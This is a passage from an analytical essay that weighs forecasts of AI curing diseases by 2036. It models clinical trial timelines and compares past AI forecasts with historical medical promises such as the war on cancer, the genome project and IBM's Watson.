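| Compute grows twice as fast | mid-2040 | 1.5 years |
| Work before trials is 100× faster, not 10× | early 2041 | 0.9 years |

Here, growing twice as fast means that the doubling time of training compute falls from 5.2 months to 2.6, so compute grows 25-fold a year instead of fivefold. The table assumes that this would halve the remaining wait for powerful AI, from three years to one and a half, which overstates the saving because the wait also depends on algorithms and data. Faster growth in compute would save more time than halving the length of the trials only if powerful AI were otherwise at least about 11 years away, and in that case the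 2036 deadline would be missed anyway.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei has no good reason to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. If AI became vastly smarter, it might do a program's early research almost instantly, but by Amdahl's law this would save at most another half a year per attempt. Such an AI would matter much more if it could predict trial results well enough that first attempts rarely failed, or find early markers that shortened trials.

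Trial time matters most among the inputs people could change, but the arrival date of powerful AI is the most uncertain input. Plausible dates run from 2027 to 2050 or later, and each year of delay pushes every result back by a year.

### What could overturn the estimate

Some diseases may need a whole new kind of treatment, in which case five years of work before trials is far too short. *Timelines of translational science* found that new drug technologies took a median of 29 years from their beginnings to the first clinical trial, and that trials then took about 8 more. If AI did the 29 years of work ten times as fast and trials stayed the same, the total would be

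2.9 + 8 = 10.9 years

A technology that researchers began to develop in January 2027 would produce its first medicine in late 2037. Amdahl's law gives a larger speedup here, about 3.4-fold, because AI affects more of the process, but the medicine would still come too late to meet the forecasts.

The estimate would also be shorter if AI found that many existing drugs could treat other diseases. Researchers already know a lot about the safety of these drugs, so they could skip most of the early work and test them side by side. Britain's RECOVERY trial compared more than a dozen treatments this way during the COVID-19 pandemic. Works in Progress reports that within a few months the trial had found that dexamethasone, a cheap generic drug, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The obstacle is often money, since companies have little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug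 that anyone can sell.

Platform therapies could make the number of treatable diseases grow faster than the number of approvals. Many gene therapies consist of a delivery method and a genetic sequence that edits or silences a harmful gene. Works in Progress suggests that regulators could approve the delivery method once and let developers swap in sequences for other mutations, or even other diseases, without a new approval each time. If the first such therapy took 7.5 years from January 2027, developers would have more than two years before November 2036 to adapt it to other diseases, and might adapt it to hundreds if they used AI to design the sequences.

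This would transform the outlook for rare diseases, 95% of which have no approved treatment. Christopher Austin, then the director of NCATS, calculated that at the existing rate it would take 2,000 years to have a treatment for every rare disease (*Rare Diseases Constitute a 'Public Health Issue,' NCATS Director Warns*, Pulmonary Fibrosis News). He called for methods that tackle many diseases at once.

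There are thousands of rare diseases, so a successful platform might let Amodei say truthfully that most known diseases have a treatment. But rare diseases together affect at most about 6% of people, and few of the 20 most harmful diseases come from a single faulty gene that a new sequence could correct. Heart disease, most cancers and depression would still need separate treatments.

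## Checking against past forecasts and other forecasters

The three cases add up a list of steps, so they leave out any delay or shortcut that nobody thought to list. Psychologists call this the inside view. The outside view sets the details aside and relies on how similar forecasts turned out.

Daniel Kahneman, who popularized the distinction, learned it while helping to write a school textbook. His team expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After they made this estimate, Kahneman asked a colleague how comparable teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

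It is hard to decide which past forecasts to compare with Amodei's. His forecast is about AI, comes from someone who sells AI, and predicts the end of diseases, and each comparison gives a different answer. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, which took 39. The archive lists only failures, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the most publicized predictions, and one of the five it has settled came true. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. Less publicized forecasts have done better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges their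 predictions "just right" overall.

Past cases can also mislead if something important has changed since. In August and September 2025, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, estimated when AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many of the pessimists argued that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution in the next two years is

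1 − e^(−2/25) ≈ 8%

The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of the problems by 2027, and AI solved one in September 2026. The historical rate was correct, but it described mathematics without capable AI. Amodei could likewise argue that any historical rate in medicine, even if correct, describes medicine without capable AI.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from several groups, including Todd's own, with what had happened by October 2026. Todd had made his forecasts in a March 2025 article and as a member of LEAP in August 2025.

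| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
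| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd writes that anyone who had stretched the leaders' "six months" to between 6 and 18 months would have done well.

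Even careful forecasters underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to reach 94% more than three years later than it did. He says one mistake was to think in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. This is easier to see with the odds of success, which are 1 to 49 for a model that solves 2% of the problems. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Another 34-fold increase would have brought the score to 96% by the end of 2026, while adding another 39 points would have brought it to only 80%.

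Todd's conclusion is a little too strong. His measures tend to rise together, so they are closer to one surprise than to six separate ones. Other forecasters also did well over part of the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The same group was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. When forecasters missed, they usually underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters in a separate study had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

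Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecasts much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November update found horizons of up to 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but her original forecast looks more accurate than her revision.

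Gary Marcus calls a quick cure for mental illness "absolute fantasy". Todd recalls that Marcus also said "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon solve mathematical problems. Marcus's confidence is therefore weak evidence, though his point that cancer is many diseases still holds. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

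### Promises to cure diseases

**Cancer.** In December 1969, campaigners told President Nixon in a full-page newspaper advertisement that he could cure cancer, and proposed doing it by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The age-adjusted cancer death rate that year was about 199 per 100,000 Americans. It was slightly higher in 1976 and kept rising until it peaked at 215 in 1991. By 2022 it had fallen to about 142, 34% below the peak and 29% below the 1971 level. Much of that fall came from people smoking less.

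Research greatly improved survival for some cancers. In the 1960s, most children with the most common childhood leukemia died of it, while about 90% now survive. Progress against cancer as a whole was much slower than promised. In 2003 the director of the US National Cancer Institute set another deadline, to eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015, but about 596,000 Americans died of it that year.

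**The human genome.** When scientists announced a draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Clinton said it was conceivable that our children's children would know cancer "only as a constellation of stars". Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, expected genetic diagnosis within ten years, the first treatments about five years later, and a complete transformation of medicine in perhaps 15 to 20 years.

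The FDA's main drug center approved 27 new drugs in 2000, 21 in 2010 and 53 in 2020. Some of the later drugs came from genetic research, including two cholesterol drugs approved in 2015, when Collins expected treatments to start. Researchers developed them after finding that people with certain variants of a gene called PCSK9 had very low cholesterol and little heart disease. Collins was roughly right about when the first treatments would arrive, but approvals roughly doubled in 20 years, which isn't a complete transformation.

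**Watson for Oncology.** IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon adapted it to recommend cancer treatments. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas said it would use Watson in its mission to eradicate cancer. The center spent $62 million on the project and stopped it in 2016 without using the system on patients. In early 2017 IBM expected that a related product, Watson for Oncology, would by the end of the year cover the types of cancer that make up 80% of cases worldwide.

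IBM came close to that goal. By 2018 it said that the product supported 13 kinds of cancer and that 230 hospitals used it. But that year the news site STAT reported that internal documents described some of the product's advice as unsafe and incorrect. Doctors had trained it partly on invented patient cases. No trial showed that its advice helped people live longer, and IBM sold most of its health business in 2022.

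People remember these three cases because they disappointed, so the cases can't show how often medical promises fail. Some promises have done much better. In 1967 the World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years, and the last natural case occurred in October 1977. A similar campaign against polio, begun in 1988, missed its deadline of 2000, but by then cases had fallen by more than 99%, which would pass a test that required a 95% drop. Both campaigns started with an effective vaccine, whereas Amodei's ten years also have to cover finding and testing the treatments.

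### AI-designed drugs

Promises about drugs entering trials have shorter deadlines, and several of those deadlines have already passed. Recursion, the company behind REC-994, set out in its early years to find treatments for 100 genetic diseases by 2025. It had no treatments on the market at the end of that year.

Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, planned to have its first drugs in human trials by the end of 2025 and then moved the goal to the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). On November 17, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive results from tests before human trials, but Hassabis still spoke of driving the first programs "towards clinical trials". If a first patient takes one of the drugs in January 2027, approval would come in early 2034 if trials and review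 take seven years, or in mid-2037 if they take the industry average of 10.5 years.

At least 75 AI drugs had reached trials by the end of 2023, so a delay at one company doesn't mean that such drugs can't get that far. But Axios reported that none had won FDA approval by July 2026. In *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei said in August that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not delivered.

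### Why the two records point in opposite directions

Part of the difference comes from who made the forecasts. Todd mostly scored people who answered a researcher's question and had little to gain from a high number. The medical promises came from politicians, campaigners and companies that wanted money or support. The company leaders Todd scored were also over-optimistic, but only slightly.

The larger difference is that the medical promises depended on a long series of steps after the first one. A FrontierMath score rises as soon as a developer trains a better model, and the developer can check the answers within hours. In all three medical cases, the first step went well. Congress paid for the cancer research, scientists finished the genome two years early, and IBM taught Watson about most of the cancers it had named. But better health did not follow on time. Anyone who had scored only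 sequencing speed, as Todd scored benchmarks, would have called the genome forecasters too cautious. ProMarket describes a similar pattern in AI drug discovery, which has improved molecules much more than the choice of what to treat.

Todd's record is therefore the better guide to how fast AI will improve, and it is a reason to distrust late dates for powerful AI. If Amodei's January 2026 forecast of "one to two years" has to be lengthened as much as other leaders' forecasts, powerful AI will arrive between 2027 and early 2032. But Todd tested that rule over months, and it may not hold over years.

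The medical record is more relevant to trials and falling death rates. Discovery lies in between. Progress on work that can be checked quickly, such as protein design, may surprise people as it did in mathematics, while choosing the right target for Alzheimer's looks more like the problems that followed the genome project. If AI removed the slow steps themselves, for example by finding reliable early markers, the medical record would mislead as the Millennium record did, because no drug program in it had that help.

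### What other forecasters expect

In 2025 Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* predicted that few if any drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from the AI tools of 2025, let alone later ones, mainly because laboratory experiments and trials are slow. It did expect AI to significantly affect early-stage development by 2030. An approval for rentosertib in 2029 or 2030 wouldn't refute the forecast, because Insilico designed the drug with older tools. If help with preparing documents for regulators counts as a benefit, the forecast will probably turn out false, since companies already use recent AI for that. The forecast makes more sense as a claim about the discovery and design of drugs.

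In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults in August, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. Employees see new models early, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to join an AI company, and many employees will profit if the company succeeds. Even if the employees are right, a Nobel-level discovery in 2030 could be in physics, and one in biology would still have to be developed into a medicine.

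LEAP's members estimated what share of sales of recently approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs. The median expert expected 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, the public expected 15% and superforecasters 45%, making this one of the few questions on which superforecasters were more optimistic than experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports wide disagreement among the experts, with the most optimistic quarter expecting at least 50% in 2040 and the most pessimistic quarter 10% or less. BioPharma BoardRoom's *CPHI Annual Report predicts AI to transform all processes in drug development* reports a much higher forecast from an industry survey, that AI will help discover or develop 52% of the drugs approved in 2030, but this definition is broad enough that it could include almost any use of AI. None of these figures measures how well the drugs will work.

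Anyone can submit a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction platform. For its question *How many drugs will be approved by the FDA in 2035?* (2020), the median forecast is 69, about 1.5 times the recent average of 47, and the middle half of the forecasts runs from 42 to 116. Even 116 would be about 2.5 times the recent average, far from a tenfold increase, though only 19 people took part.

Traders on Manifold, who bet play money, were more hopeful in December 2025. In *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure*, they gave a 55% chance that the agency would approve an AI-developed cure before 2030 for a major illness that had none. The illness must affect at least a million people, and the treatment must completely cure more than half of them. A drug would normally have to be well into trials to meet that deadline. The platform's record on a much easier question isn't encouraging. In January 2025,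 traders gave a 30% chance in *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* Given the FDA's usual review time, the developer would have had to apply almost immediately. By December the estimate had fallen to 9%, and no such drug was approved.

The most useful forecasts about health come from LEAP's June and July 2026 survey, because its members had to assume a given speed of AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results.

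| | 2023 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

LEAP's 2025 description of rapid progress included AI that independently develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* puts the average expert's estimate for that scenario by 2030 at 23%, though a commenter argues that this misreports the question.

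With rapid progress, deaths from the three infections fall 80% in 27 years, or about 5.8% a year. A 95% fall at that pace would take until about 2073. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make the main difference, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high.

US life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. The median expert expects a gain of 16 years over the next 77 years if AI progress is rapid. Further gains are harder now that few people die young. Demographers have estimated that ending every cancer death would add only about three years, since most people who die of cancer are old and would soon die of something else. A gain of 16 years would therefore also require enormous progress against heart disease, dementia and other diseases of old age. The experts may expect something close to what Amodei describes, but they were asked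 about 2100, so it is unclear how much of the gain they expect by 2036.

LEAP's members have tended to underestimate AI, but that matters less here because they had to assume rapid progress for this question. Their judgment of medicine is harder to assess, since most of them are experts on AI, economics or policy. In an earlier long-range tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts and superforecasters easily beat the public on short-run questions but did no better than simple algorithms.
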